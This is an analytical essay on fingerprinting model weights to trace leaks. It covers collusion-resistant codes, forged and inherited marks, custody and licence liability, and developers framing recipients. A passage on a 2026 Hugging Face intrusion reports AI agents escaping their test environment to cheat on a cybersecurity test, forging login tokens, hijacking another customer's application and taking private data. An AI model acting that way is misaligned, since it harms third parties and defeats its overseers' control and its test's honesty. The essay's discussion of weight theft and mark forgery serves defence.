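Suppose the developer embeds each 1 to read as +1 and each 0 to read as −1. If firms 17 and 52 average their weights, a position where both hold a 1 still reads as +1. Where their bits differ, the reading is 0, and small disturbances determine which bit the tracer sees. Averaging therefore satisfies the marking assumption if each reading is a weighted sum of the weights and the developer embedded every bit correctly.

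In practice, embedding is often imperfect, and retraining a merged model can change bits on which all the colluders agreed. A model's answers also don't depend on its weights in such a simple way, so a merged model can give an answer to a secret prompt that none of the original copies would give. How much these errors endanger innocent recipients depends on the code.

### The block-design code in DeepMarks

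Chen and colleagues released DeepMarks in 2018 and revised it in 2019. Their fingerprints come from a balanced incomplete block design, which chooses groups of positions so that every pair of positions appears together in exactly one group. Each recipient gets one group, and their fingerprint has 0s in that group's positions and 1s everywhere else. Their small example has seven recipients.

| Recipient | Fingerprint | Positions of the 0s |
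|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0010111 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 0101101 | 1, 3, 6 |
| 3 | 0111010 | 1, 5, 7 |
| 4 | 1001011 | 2, 3, 5 |
| 5 | 1011100 | 2, 6, 7 |
| 6 | 1100110 | 3, 4, 7 |
| 7 | 1110001 | 4, 5, 6 |

(The published matrix has a 1 in place of recipient 4's first 0, which breaks the design.)

The tracer counts a position as a 1 only if its reading is above 0.85, so after averaging, a position counts as a 1 only if every colluder has a 1 there. Recipients 6 and 7 produce 1100000, which no other group can produce, so the tracer can name both. If each fingerprint has k 0s, the code identifies every member of any coalition of up to k − 1. The experiments used a code with 31 recipients, 31 positions and six 0s in each fingerprint, which covers coalitions of up to five.

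DeepMarks is consistent with Boneh and Shaw's proof that no binary code can always identify a colluder, because the two make different assumptions. The proof lets colluders choose either bit wherever their copies differ, while DeepMarks assumes that the tracer always reads a 0 there. Its code can be short and exact because it is designed for colluders who average their copies equally and a tracer who makes no mistakes.

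Chen and colleagues tested the code on two image classifiers, one for handwritten digits and one for small photographs. They simulated 10,000 coalitions of each size. With up to five colluders, the tracer found every colluder and accused no innocent recipients. With larger coalitions, false accusations appeared and the detection rate eventually fell to 19.35%. The seven-recipient code shows how a false accusation can happen. Any three of recipients 4, 5, 6 and 7 produce 1000000, so if three of them collude, the mark fits the fourth equally well.

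The results were almost the same for both classifiers, which Chen and colleagues attribute partly to the tracer reading the bits correctly. The experiments therefore tested the fingerprint code more than how well a network can carry it. In the 2019 version, Chen and colleagues trained each copy until the tracer could read its fingerprint without error, and the tracer named a single recipient only if every bit matched.

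### What a misread bit does to the guarantee

Suppose recipients 6 and 7 collude and the tracer misreads the second 1 in 1100000 as a 0. The result is 1000000, which no pair can produce but any three of recipients 4 to 7 can. Recipients 4 and 5, who are innocent, then look as guilty as 6 and 7.

Chen and colleagues observed reading errors when someone embedded a new fingerprint in the same layer as the old one. On average, 6% of the bits (about two of the 31) were wrong in the digit classifier and 1% in the photograph classifier. When small coalitions embedded new fingerprints this way before averaging their models, the detection rate dropped significantly.

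Karim and colleagues built their own version of a DeepMarks-style code, using a different network from the original, to compare with their own method. The tracer accused an innocent recipient in 50% of coalitions, and in 58% of those small enough for the code's guarantee to apply. The researchers attribute this to errors in reading the bits. These figures are not error rates for the original system, but they show that a code with a perfect theoretical guarantee can produce frequent false accusations when the bits are read imperfectly.

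Such errors were also common in their own marks. When they averaged two copies, the tracer misread bits on which both copies agreed 11% of the time for satellite signals and 14% of the time for photographs. A tracer with a 14% chance of misreading each bit would read a 31-bit fingerprint without error only about once in 100 attempts.

### Tardos codes read from a model's answers

A Tardos code requires no assumption about how colluders combine their copies. Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González (2023) used one for marks that the tracer reads from a model's answers, in *Towards Traitor Tracing in Black-and-White-Box DNN Watermarking with Tardos-based Codes*. They trained 100 copies of a small handwritten-digit classifier. They also trained each copy on 1,000 secret images, and the recipient's fingerprint determined which of the ten digits the copy should return for each image.

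They then averaged the weights of several copies and counted how often the merged model returned a digit that was in none of the colluders' fingerprints. Each such answer violates the marking assumption.

| Copies in the model | No further change | After fine-tuning | After pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.0% | 2.3% | 19.0% |
| Two, averaged | 4.3% | 15.1% | 31.7% |
| Six, averaged | 5.6% | 15.6% | 29.0% |

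The tracer still identified a colluder in every test, including 2,500 coalitions of six, but it needed more images when the assumption failed more often.

These violations are less dangerous to innocent recipients than misread bits in DeepMarks. Like misread bits in any Tardos code, they weaken the evidence against the colluders without raising innocent recipients' average scores. The researchers allowed a false-positive rate of one in a million, too low for an experiment of this size to check. Their tracer judged scores against those of colluders and innocent recipients in simulated coalitions. If a real leaker altered the model in a way the simulations didn't cover, innocent recipients' scores might not follow the simulated pattern.

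In a later paper, *Collusion-resistant Black-box Watermarking in Federated Learning through Weight Relevance Analysis*, Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González had 100 participants jointly train a digit classifier. With the simplest embedding method, every copy gave all the right answers to the secret images that test for the mark, but the tracer could no longer rely on those answers once participants had merged their copies.

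The problem was worse in deeper networks. *BlackCATT* reports that a merged model's answers to the secret images were often almost unrelated to those of the original copies. Its solution is to simulate collusion during embedding. The developer averages each copy with several others and trains it so that the average returns an answer belonging to one of the two recipients. The developer also adjusts the secret images to make the right answers easier to learn.

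That last step could affect innocent recipients, because the bound on false accusations assumes that the images are independent of the answers in the fingerprints, and the adjustment uses those answers. An adjusted image might favour one label in any model, which would raise the score of every recipient whose fingerprint has that label for the image. *BlackCATT* concludes that the images can't be expected to be exactly independent, but that independence is a reasonable approximation for up to 60 participants. This conclusion rests on the test with a deliberately lenient threshold, in which false accusations stayed within the 10% allowance.

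### Two ways of carrying the mark in ZK-Trace

ZK-Trace, which Karim and colleagues released in September 2026, uses Tardos codes and checks the risk to innocent recipients separately for each accusation. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the model for each recipient to add that recipient's secret fingerprint. The main tests used ten recipients and ResNet-18 networks that sorted either satellite-signal interference into six kinds or small photographs into ten categories.

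One version reads the fingerprint from the weights. ResNet-18 has layers that rescale the signals passing through it, and the tracer combines their 4,800 scaling factors in 512 ways, each giving one bit. The other version reads the fingerprint from features, the numbers inside the network that represent an input. The tracer submits 2,048 fixed inputs and gets one bit from the features each input produces.

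| | Mark in weights | Mark in features |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 512 bits | 2,048 bits |
| Intended coalition size | up to 2 | up to 3 |
| Accuracy lost on satellite signals | about 4.5 points | 4.8 points |
| Accuracy lost on photographs | about 4.5 points | 6.1 points |
| Largest coalition always traced, satellite signals | 2 | 5 |
| Largest coalition always traced, photographs | 2 | 8 |

In a separate test with satellite signals, marking lowered the share of interference that copies identified correctly by an average of 10.9 percentage points across the six types, and by 18 points for the worst-affected type. A developer might accept such a large loss of accuracy in copies for a few evaluators, but not in copies for paying customers.

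The tracer never accused an innocent recipient in the tests summarised in the table, which included coalitions of up to eight. Those tests covered only 20 coalitions of each size for marks in weights and 50 for marks in features. The tracer also made no false accusations in another 400 trials, in which simulated colluders altered the recovered bits towards the majority of their own bits. These colluders did not try to imitate a chosen innocent recipient, so the trials did not test deliberate framing.

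Karim and colleagues simulated differences between satellite receivers by varying signal strength and noise. They report that tracing succeeded in all 100 trials, but that "exact single-leaker isolation", which they define as naming the owner of the copy without accusing anyone innocent, fell towards the level expected from guessing. If the tracer still named the owner every time, the failures would seem to be accusations of innocent recipients, but they give no figure for this.

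### A certificate for each accusation

The main evaluation used marks in weights from 16 training runs, ten with photographs and six with satellite signals. Each run produced ten marked copies. Karim and colleagues tested each of the 160 copies alone, then tested the 720 mixtures made by averaging every pair from the same run.

If the allowed chance of a false accusation is 1 in 1,000 per investigation, the threshold for ten recipients and 512 bits is about 101 points. When a recipient's score crosses it, a program calculates an upper limit on that chance for the actual recovered bits and biases. The tracer makes a certified accusation only if this limit is no more than 1 in 1,000.

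The program uses interval arithmetic, which replaces each number with a range that is certain to contain the true value, so rounding errors can't make the risk appear smaller than it is. Another person can check the resulting certificate by repeating the calculation.

The tracer correctly identified all 160 single copies and named at least one colluder for 712 of the 720 mixtures. The eight it missed were all from the photograph classifier. It accused no innocent recipients, and all 880 certificates passed.

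These tests involved 7,200 comparisons between a suspect model and an innocent recipient. Even if the 880 investigations had been independent, finding no false accusations would only rule out rates above about 1 in 300 with 95% confidence. They were not independent, because the mixtures reused the same 160 copies. The experiment alone therefore can't establish an error rate of 1 in 1,000, which depends on the certificates and the assumption behind them.

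### The independence premise

The certificates assume that an innocent recipient's fingerprint had no influence on the suspect model. Given the biases, the recovered bits must not make any bit of that fingerprint easier to predict. This is plausible if the colluders have seen only their own copies.

The premise fails if the registry leaks. If someone learned firm 17's 512-bit fingerprint and produced a model that carried it, firm 17 would score about 340 points, the same as if its own copy had leaked undamaged. The certificate would pass, because the program calculates the chance of such a score for a fingerprint drawn at random and cannot detect that someone copied this one. Even if someone learned and copied only about 30% of the bits, and the rest were unrelated to firm 17's, firm 17 would reach the threshold about half the time.

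Feedback can cause the same problem more gradually. If outsiders can submit models and learn which recipients they match, or how high the scores are, each result reveals something about the secret fingerprints. If someone then uses those results to adjust a model, that model is no longer independent of the fingerprints. The developer can reduce this risk by restricting access to the detector, limiting repeated queries and not publishing scores.

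Karim and colleagues note that the premise also covers how a model comes under investigation. If someone who has seen the registry picks one suspect model out of thousands because it resembles firm 17's fingerprint, the fingerprint has influenced the evidence even though nobody changed the model. The certificates also assume that the developer is honest, since the developer knows every fingerprint and could embed one again.

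A passing certificate can't show that these conditions held. To check them, a judge would need records of who had access to the registry and the detector, and of how the tracer came to examine the model.

### From small classifiers to large language models

The calculation behind a certificate uses only the recovered bits, the biases and the number of recipients, so it would work the same way for a language model if the independence premise held. The experiments leave uncertain whether a developer could embed a long enough fingerprint without harming the model, and whether the tracer could still read it after a merger.

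A fingerprint that withstands collusion in a small network will not necessarily do so in a larger one. ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, while even a small modern language model has billions. A larger network should have more room for a fingerprint, as Rodríguez-Lois and Pérez-González expected, but *BlackCATT* found that simple embedding failed to withstand collusion in deeper networks.

Language models also produce text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. *BlackCATT* suggests that its method would need an extra component to work on generative models, such as a private classifier that converts each output into a label. Nasery and colleagues tested coalitions on a language model, but their colluders compared the answers of separate copies and did not average the weights.

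The recipients in these experiments were also more alike than real ones might be. All ten of Karim and colleagues' satellite stations used data from the same measurement campaign. Licensees of a language model could fine-tune their copies for different languages or tasks before anyone merged them, which might produce errors not seen in these tests.

### Copied marks

An attacker can also place an innocent recipient's mark in a model without a coalition or guessing any bits, most easily when the mark is public. Each station in ZK-Trace has a secret fingerprint and a public mark that shows it contributed to the shared model. Karim and colleagues copied a station's public mark and obtained a perfect match. When the tracer used the secret fingerprint instead, it never accused the station in ten such trials.

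Each station also has a secret credential, and can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it knows the secret without revealing it. In the tests, the real station's proof succeeded in all ten trials, and every forgery failed. The proof shows only that the organisation answering the accusation is the one that registered. It does not clear a station of leaking its copy, because a guilty station has a valid credential too.

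Xiong, Wu and colleagues point out in *iSeal* that a developer who marks a model with secret prompts and answers may have to reveal at least one pair in court, where the accused can see it. They worry that the accused will then train the model to forget that answer. The disclosure would also let someone train another model to give the same answer to that prompt.

The danger from disclosed prompts depends on how many matching answers the tracer requires. If one is enough, a single disclosure makes the evidence unreliable. Suppose instead that the developer picked each answer from three candidates, and that the tracer uses 256 prompts, requires 128 matches, and revealed ten prompts in an earlier case. An unrelated model trained on those ten answers would match all ten and, by chance, at most about 82 of the other 246 on average. The average total would be at most about 92, still well below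 128. The developer can protect innocent recipients further by never counting a disclosed prompt again, which requires keeping enough unused prompts for later cases.

Once firm 17's copy has leaked online, anyone can download it, modify it and release another version with the same fingerprint. The tracer can correctly link these versions to firm 17's copy, but that does not show that firm 17 leaked a second time.

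### Inherited marks

A model can also acquire a recipient's mark without anyone intending to copy it. In distillation, a developer trains a new model, called the student, to imitate an existing one. Karim and colleagues tested whether their marks would pass to the student. Marks in weights disappeared, but marks in features survived in all 20 runs where the student learned to reproduce the original model's features, and in 19 of 20 runs where the student had a larger network. When the student imitated only the original model's outputs, the mark disappeared in every run.

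In the one failed run with a larger network, the student's mark was nearly random. The true recipient scored about 55 points, far below the threshold, so the tracer missed the source, but it did not accuse anyone else.

Developers usually count a mark's survival as a success, because a thief can't remove the mark by training a new model. But an innocent recipient's mark can also appear in weights the recipient never had. For example, firm 17 might let a customer train a smaller model from its copy, with the developer's permission. If that model later leaked, the tracer would find firm 17's fingerprint even though firm 17's own copy had never left its servers.

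The kind of mark determines whether another model can acquire it through an ordinary chatbot. ZK-Trace's marks did not pass to student models that saw only the marked model's outputs, but answers that the marked model was trained to give can pass if they appear in the student's training data. To clear itself, the accused recipient would need to show how the other model acquired the mark.

### Methods that claim to resist forgery

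For language models, "forgery resistance" usually means that an impostor can't falsely claim to own someone else's model. Xiong and colleagues compare seven methods and say that only WLM, Instructional Fingerprinting and their own system, iSeal, have it. These three add a mark through training. The other four, HuRef, REEF, ProFLingo and TRAP, rely on traits that a model already has. Xiong and colleagues argue that anyone with enough access could find similar traits and present them as proof of ownership.

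In iSeal, a trusted authority gives each developer a random key of 32 hexadecimal digits. The key determines an encoder, a program that turns ordinary text into scrambled prompts, and the developer trains the model to recover the original text. In a dispute, a judge sends the prompts and checks whether the answers are similar enough to the text held by the authority. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible keys, so two developers are extremely unlikely to receive the same key.

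Xiong and colleagues report that verification succeeded every time on 12 language models under more than ten kinds of attack, including attempts to remove the mark or disguise the answers. This shows that a thief would struggle to hide a stolen model. On forgery, they report that changing even one part of the key makes verification fail, which is evidence against accidental matches and guessed keys. It does not show what would happen if someone obtained the real encoder and trained another model with it. The method also assumes that the judge and the authority are trustworthy.

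Chain & Hash, whose trained answers disappeared after fine-tuning in an earlier comparison, prevents the claimant from choosing which answers count as correct. A cryptographic hash of the full set of questions and possible answers determines the correct answer to each question. The claimant therefore can't look at an unrelated model's responses and then declare them to be the fingerprint. With ten questions and 256 possible answers to each, a claimant would have to try about 10²⁴ sets of questions to find one that an unrelated model happened to answer entirely correctly.

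This protects against an invented test but not a copied mark. Anyone who learned firm 17's questions and answers could train another model to give the same answers, and the hash would still match, showing that the developer had chosen them properly.

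## When the recipient's copy was stolen

Even a perfect, unforged match with firm 17's fingerprint shows only which copy leaked, because the weights on firm 17's server, its backup drives and a thief's laptop all carry the same fingerprint.

Longer fingerprints and collusion-resistant codes don't help, because they only make it more certain that the tracer has identified the right copy. Karim and colleagues designed their system for authorised stations that misuse their own copies, and they treat access by unauthorised people as a separate problem. To find the culprit, an investigator has to work out where the copy went after the developer made it.

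### Where firm 17's copy could leak

Suppose firm 17 downloads its copy in March and stores it on a company server. It runs the model on a cloud host's machines, lets a contractor fine-tune it, and backs up its servers every night. It deletes the model in December, when its licence ends. The weights appear online the following April.

| Stage | Who could take the weights | Evidence that would show it |
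|---|---|---|
| Download | Someone who intercepts the transfer or steals the download password | The developer's log of downloads, with times and addresses |
| Storage | An employee, an intruder, or a visitor who reaches the server | File-access logs, records of large outgoing transfers, door records |
| Cloud host | The host's staff, an intruder in its systems, or someone using firm 17's login | The host's administrator logs and login history |
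| Contractor | The contractor's staff, or an intruder on its network | Transfer records and the contractor's own logs |
| Backups | A backup administrator, or someone who obtains an old drive | Logs of restored files and an inventory of drives |
| Deletion | Whoever finds a discarded drive or a copy nobody deleted | Disk-wiping records and searches for remaining copies |

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights and reports that attackers have used the vast majority of them against real systems. Its advice is mainly for AI developers, but it also considers models that another organisation runs on its own machines, as firm 17 does.

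One way to steal the weights is to take a copy that the security team has forgotten or never knew about. A researcher may make a temporary copy and keep it, or a backup may sit on a less secure system. RAND gives the example of a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee whose stolen laptop held personal records on 17.5 million people. If a thief took the weights from such a laptop, the logs of firm 17's main server could be complete and still contain no record of the theft.

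Attackers can get in through a contractor even if it never handles the model. They reached the retailer Target's customer data by first breaking into a heating and ventilation company that had access to Target's network. Inside firm 17, legal or technical staff may also hold emergency credentials that bypass the usual controls.

Insiders are hard to investigate because the same action can have different explanations. RAND points out that someone recruiting an employee can lie about who they are and what they want. An employee who thinks AI companies should be more open might copy the weights for a fake transparency campaign run by a competitor. The access log would identify the employee's account, but investigators would need messages, payments or testimony to learn the motive.

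A lack of evidence of a break-in is also hard to interpret. RAND notes that most intrusions by the most capable groups last for years before anyone discovers them, so clean logs don't prove that nobody broke in. But a guilty firm can also claim that an undetected intruder took its copy. Firm 17 controls most of the evidence that could test this explanation, and it may have deleted its logs before the leak was discovered.

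### The Hugging Face intrusion

A recipient can also lose files through a breach at a company that stores them. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other organisations. OpenAI (2026) explained that the models were looking for solutions to a cybersecurity test so they could cheat on it.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported unauthorised access to internal datasets and to credentials used by its services. The company was still assessing whether the intrusion affected customer or partner data. It had found no evidence of tampering with public models. Its investigators had more than 17,000 recorded events, enough to reconstruct the timeline, but they did not know which AI model was behind the attack.

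OpenAI said in its later technical report that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also copied rows from private datasets and took a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. An agent got that file with a login token forged using Hugging Face's signing material, so a stronger account password would not have stopped it.

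If firm 17 had kept its marked copy in an account that someone entered this way, its own logs might show nothing unusual. The evidence that could clear the firm would be in the host's records, which the firm might need the host's cooperation to see.

Even the host's records could point to another innocent party. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had also reached beyond Hugging Face to Modal Labs, which rents out computing power. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agent that took the private file was working from inside a Modal customer's hijacked application. An investigator who had only the downloader's internet address might have blamed that customer. The customer may have been careless in not requiring a login for the application, but did not take the file. Modal said its own platform was not compromised.

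The two companies identified the culprit by comparing records. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in, and it had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. None of this evidence would have been in the stolen files.

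OpenAI distinguishes a compromise of a whole platform from access to individual accounts with exposed credentials. It found that its agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other services during the incident. The difference matters for a recipient accused of a leak. The host may find evidence of a platform-wide compromise in its administrator logs, but an intruder using firm 17's password looks to the host like firm 17 logging in as usual. The firm may also be at fault for exposing the password.

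### Four kinds of responsibility

"Firm 17 leaked the model" could mean that the firm published the weights on purpose, that it was careless with them, or only that they got out while it was responsible for them. A perfect match supports each of these claims differently.

| Kind of responsibility | What the developer has to show | What a perfect match proves |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate release | Someone acting for firm 17 chose to release the weights | Which copy they came from, but not who released them or why |
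| Negligence | Firm 17 failed to take reasonable care, and this allowed the leak | Which copy they came from, but not how firm 17 protected it |
| Breach of a strict duty of custody | The weights escaped while firm 17 was answerable for them, whatever care it took | Much of the case, though not where or when they escaped |
| No fault | Nothing, because firm 17 met its obligations or the weights escaped elsewhere | Nothing that contradicts firm 17's account |

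More than one kind of responsibility can apply to the same leak. Mistral blamed the "miqu" leak on a deliberate act by an employee of an early-access customer. That act would not by itself mean the customer was careless, but the customer could still be liable if its contract made it responsible for its employees' actions or for any loss of the weights.

To prove negligence, the developer has to show what reasonable care required. RAND describes five levels of security, each meant to withstand more capable attackers than the last. At level 2, the custodian keeps weights only on servers, encrypts them, records every access in a log that nobody can edit, and either blocks unauthorised copies or searches for them regularly. This should stop most opportunistic professionals, but it isn't designed to stop insiders.

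Level 3 covers theft by insiders and organised criminals. It requires that even authorised users can't read the weights directly, that several people approve any full copy, and that no third-party service has access. Firm 17's arrangement with its contractor could break that last rule. RAND says its levels are not a complete standard, so missing one of these measures does not automatically make a firm negligent. The developer would also have to show that the missing measure contributed to the theft. Poor encryption on a backup drive is irrelevant if an employee copied the weights from the main server.

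Some of these defences work less well for the smaller models that firms often license. In one of RAND's examples, a protected server can send out at most 400 kilobytes of data an hour, or about 3.5 gigabytes a year. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take 285 years to steal, while a model with 7 billion parameters, stored at four bits each, would take one year.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extend RAND's framework to the techniques used to build models and keep its existing levels for protecting weights. The experts they consulted considered weaknesses in people and procedures highly exploitable, even by the least capable attackers.

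A leak may justify an investigation into firm 17's security, but it doesn't show that the firm was negligent. A developer's argument that careful firms don't lose weights is more convincing if the model was left on an open server than if a government stole it. RAND cites serious breaches at US intelligence agencies, Google and Microsoft, all of which had invested heavily in security. It also concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach security level 5, which is meant to withstand the most capable states.

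### What a licence can settle in advance

A licence can determine which kind of responsibility the developer has to prove. Licences for openly released models usually don't require recipients to keep the weights secure. The Apache 2.0 licence for gpt-oss-120b, for example, lets recipients redistribute them. Developers usually negotiate licences for restricted weights in private, so their terms are harder to find out.

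Confidentiality agreements commonly require a recipient to protect information as carefully as its own secrets, and with at least reasonable care. If firm 17 signed such a clause, the developer would have to show that the firm's security fell short. A more precise licence could list the required measures, such as encryption and uneditable logs. Both sides could then check whether the firm had followed the list, although a firm could take every listed measure and still have the weights stolen.

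A duty to report breaches promptly can help an innocent recipient. If firm 17 reported a break-in in June, ten months before the weights appeared, its explanation would be more credible than if it first mentioned the break-in after being accused. A firm planning a leak could report a fake break-in, but it would have to do so early and face an investigation while the evidence was fresh.

Audit rights let the developer or an independent examiner inspect firm 17's logs, but they are useful only if the licence also says how long the firm must keep those logs. In the example, if logs expired after 90 days, those from the day of the theft would be gone by April, even if the thief had copied the weights on the day firm 17 deleted its copy.

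The liability clause determines who pays when nobody can prove what happened. The argument for a strict duty is that firm 17 chooses its staff, host and contractor, while the developer can't see inside its systems. The objection is that firm 17 would pay even for an attack that no company could have stopped. It might also be unable to recover the money from its cloud host, since hosts often limit their liability. Insurance or a cap on damages could make a strict duty more acceptable. Paying under such a clause is not an admission that the firm released the weights, and the developer would be wrong to announce it as one.

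### Lessons from internet addresses

US courts have dealt with a similar problem in film piracy cases, where an internet address may not identify the person who shared the film. In *Cobbler Nevada v. Gonzales*, a film company traced illegal sharing of its film *The Cobbler* to an internet address registered to Thomas Gonzales. He ran an adult foster care home where residents and visitors could use the connection.

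In 2018 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that Gonzales's status as the registered subscriber was not enough, without something more connecting him to the act, to support a claim that he had infringed the copyright. The court also rejected the company's argument that he was liable for failing to police his connection, because the company had not alleged that he encouraged or induced anyone to infringe.

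The first part of the ruling supports treating firm 17 as the holder of a copy and not automatically as the party that released it. The second part helps firm 17 less, because Gonzales had promised the film company nothing. A licensee, however, can agree by contract to guard the weights, which can create the duty that the court declined to impose on Gonzales. The comparison also weakens when fewer people have access to the weights. If only two employees could reach them, a match would be stronger evidence of who was responsible than an IP address shared by many residents and guests.

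In 2008, Michael Piatek, Tadayoshi Kohno and Arvind Krishnamurthy at the University of Washington got copyright enforcers to send infringement notices for networked printers and a wireless access point that had never shared a file. BitTorrent uses servers called trackers to list the addresses sharing each file. The researchers added the devices' addresses to these lists, and some enforcers relied on the lists without checking whether the addresses were supplying any data.

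The printers had no part in the sharing, so they resemble a recipient whose fingerprint someone has forged. A stolen copy is more like Gonzales's connection, which someone really had used. Better checking would have cleared the printers, but checking the mark on a stolen copy again only confirms that the copy was firm 17's.

### Narrowing the search

A developer can reduce the number of suspects by giving firm 17 a separately marked copy for each site or handover. If the leaked weights carry the contractor's mark, investigators can start with the people who had access to the contractor's copy. But if firm 17 received that copy and passed it on, the weights could have leaked from either company. The developer can avoid this ambiguity by sending the copy straight to the contractor. Investigators also can't use the marks to tell whether weights leaked from a server or its backups, since both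 contain the same file.

With five marked copies for each of 200 firms, the developer would need 1,000 fingerprints. Under the earlier assumptions of a quarter of the bits wrong and a total error of 1 in 1,000, the extra fingerprints raise the required length only from 98 bits to 111. But an intruder who stole all five of firm 17's copies could combine them, just as five dishonest firms could. The asymptotic estimate for Tardos codes is that resisting coalitions of five among 1,000 fingerprints takes about 1,700 bits, compared with about 270 for pairs.

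The developer could partly avoid this problem by dividing each fingerprint into two parts, one shared by all of firm 17's copies and one specific to each site. Under the marking assumption, combining the five copies would leave the shared part intact, so the tracer could identify the firm even if the intruder had scrambled the site-specific part.

Signed delivery records document the handover from the developer. Firm 17 signs a receipt containing the date and a hash of the file it received. An examiner can later confirm that the file carries the fingerprint in the registry. If the weights were online before the date on the receipt, firm 17's systems can't have been the source. Karim and colleagues have the developer commit to the registry in advance so that the developer can't substitute another fingerprint later, but they note that proving delivery requires separate evidence. A receipt can't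 rule out a leak from the developer's own store.

Access logs narrow the search from a company to the accounts that opened or copied the weights. If 40 employees could reach the server but only three accounts transferred enough data to contain the model, investigators can begin with those three, though they still have to establish who was using each one. For level 4, RAND recommends hardware that prevents anyone from editing the logs, so that a dishonest administrator can't remove an entry. Logs won't help if the thief used a copy that nobody was monitoring.

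Confidential computing can protect many copies at once. It keeps the weights encrypted except inside a protected part of a processor. The processor signs a statement of what code it is running, a process called attestation. The developer checks the statement before sending the weights, encrypted so that only that processor can read them. In RAND's version, the approved code can output the model's answers but not its weights. Anyone who stole the file from storage, a backup or a discarded drive would get only encrypted data, and destroying the key would make even forgotten copies unreadable.

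If readable weights with firm 17's mark appeared anyway, suspicion would shift from the firm's ordinary staff to people who could defeat the hardware, whoever wrote or approved the code, and the developer, which had the weights before encrypting them. When RAND published its report in 2024, confidential computing on graphics processors was not ready for production use and did not protect against physical attacks. With such hardware, technicians at the cloud host's data centre would remain suspects. Firm 17 would also need approval for any new code that used the weights, which could rule out the fine-tuning it hired the contractor to do.

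## The developer's power to frame a recipient

Firm 17 could guard its copy perfectly and still be accused of a leak, because the developer can release the same file. In ordinary fingerprinting, the developer makes every marked copy and knows every fingerprint. Cryptographers call such schemes symmetric because the developer and the recipient both know the recipient's marked copy. Camenisch (2000) describes how a malicious merchant of digital goods could spread one buyer's copy and then accuse that buyer.

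The developer's managers might deliberately leak a recipient's marked copy. A single engineer with access to the archive of marked copies could also do it without their knowledge, and an intruder could steal the archive and post any copy from it. If an engineer or an intruder was responsible, the tracing staff would find a perfect match and accuse the firm that received that copy in good faith.

The archive makes a break-in at the developer more dangerous for recipients. If a thief posts the unmarked base model, it should not match any firm's copy, apart from a small risk of coincidence, but if the thief posts any of the 200 archived copies, the evidence will point to an innocent firm.

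### A defence for guilty recipients

The same weakness helps firm 17 if it did leak its copy, because it can blame the developer. *A buyer-seller watermarking protocol* (Memon and Wong, 2001) notes that an accused buyer can claim the seller created the unauthorised copy or caused it to escape, for example through a security breach. Examining the weights can't refute this, because the file would be the same either way. Such a claim can sound plausible. When "miqu-1-70b" appeared, some people suspected Mistral of leaking its own model on purpose.

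Poh and Martin, in *On the (In)Security of Two Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocols* (2008), require a protocol to prevent both false accusations by sellers and false denials by buyers. If the developer could not have produced firm 17's copy, an innocent firm would be safer from framing, and a guilty one could no longer claim that the developer might have made the copy.

### The customer's rights problem

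*Anonymous Buyer-Seller Watermarking Protocol with Additive Homomorphism* (Deng, Weng and Preneel, 2008) credits Qiao and Nahrstedt with first pointing out this "customer's rights problem". *Watermarking Schemes and Protocols for Protecting Rightful Ownership and Customers Rights* (Qiao and Nahrstedt, 1998) argued that watermarking had protected owners but neglected legitimate customers, and that this neglect could eventually defeat the purpose of watermarking. Its protocols let customers create their own evidence that they are entitled to use a marked work. Such evidence would help a firm accused of holding a model illegally, but it would not help firm 17 much, since nobody disputes that firm 17 was entitled to its copy.

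Cryptographers had described the weakness slightly earlier. Pfitzmann and Waidner, in *Anonymous Fingerprinting* (1997), explained that a merchant using a symmetric scheme can't convince a third party of a buyer's guilt, because the leaked copy contains nothing that "he could not have made up himself". The year before, Pfitzmann had helped introduce an asymmetric scheme in which only the buyer knows the marked copy.

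Pfitzmann and Waidner also gave the buyer's protection priority over the merchant's. They were willing to consider schemes that protect the merchant only if an outside registration office is honest. They rejected the same compromise for buyers, because a wrongful conviction is "a fate much worse than losing some revenue".

The claim that the merchant can't convince anyone applies to the mark alone. A real court can also hear witnesses and examine access logs, and it may decide that the developer is telling the truth.

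Many recent tracing systems for neural networks avoid the problem by assuming an honest developer. Several are for federated learning, in which participants train a shared model by sending updates to a central server. *EmbTracker* (2026) assumes a benign server, and *BlackCATT* assumes an honest one with full access to every participant's copy. *Traceable Black-box Watermarks for Federated Learning* (2025) acknowledges that its server must know which model belongs to which participant, but treats this as a loss of anonymity rather than an opportunity for framing. These systems' false-accusation rates therefore apply only if the server is honest.

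### Would a developer frame its own customer?

Developers usually have good reasons not to frame a recipient. Publishing the weights gives away an expensive product, and customers may avoid a supplier that makes false accusations. Pfitzmann and Waidner expect that a merchant who accuses a buyer and loses the trial will damage his own reputation. But these reasons are stronger in some situations than in others.

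Suppose firm 17 has paid three years in advance, and its contract lets the developer cancel the licence and keep the money if the firm leaks the model. A developer that wanted to end the contract could falsely claim to have bought firm 17's copy from an anonymous seller and show the file privately to an arbitrator. It would not have to publish the weights, so it would risk little except being caught.

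A developer hiding its own security breach has even less to lose, because the weights have already leaked. Blaming firm 17 would let it avoid admitting the breach to investors, regulators and its other 199 customers. If the intruder posted firm 17's archived copy, the developer would only have to keep quiet about the break-in. If the intruder posted the base model, the developer would have to make a copy with firm 17's fingerprint and pass it off as the leaked one, which would be riskier because other people might have downloaded the original.

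The company's interests are also a poor guide to what an employee might do. An engineer who wanted to sell the weights, or who believed they should be public, could choose firm 17's copy so that investigators would look outside the company. The engineer would not bear the commercial loss. The argument from motive is therefore often a reasonable defence of the developer's management, but a poor defence of everyone else with access to its files.

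### What the developer keeps

A developer can make framing harder by keeping less data. The table assumes 200 copies of a model with 7 billion 16-bit weights, and random 128-bit fingerprints. In every case the developer also keeps the base model.

| What the developer keeps | Total size | How someone could produce firm 17's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Every marked copy | 2.8 terabytes | Copy one 14-gigabyte file |
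| Only the fingerprints | 3.2 kilobytes | Embed firm 17's fingerprint in the base model again |
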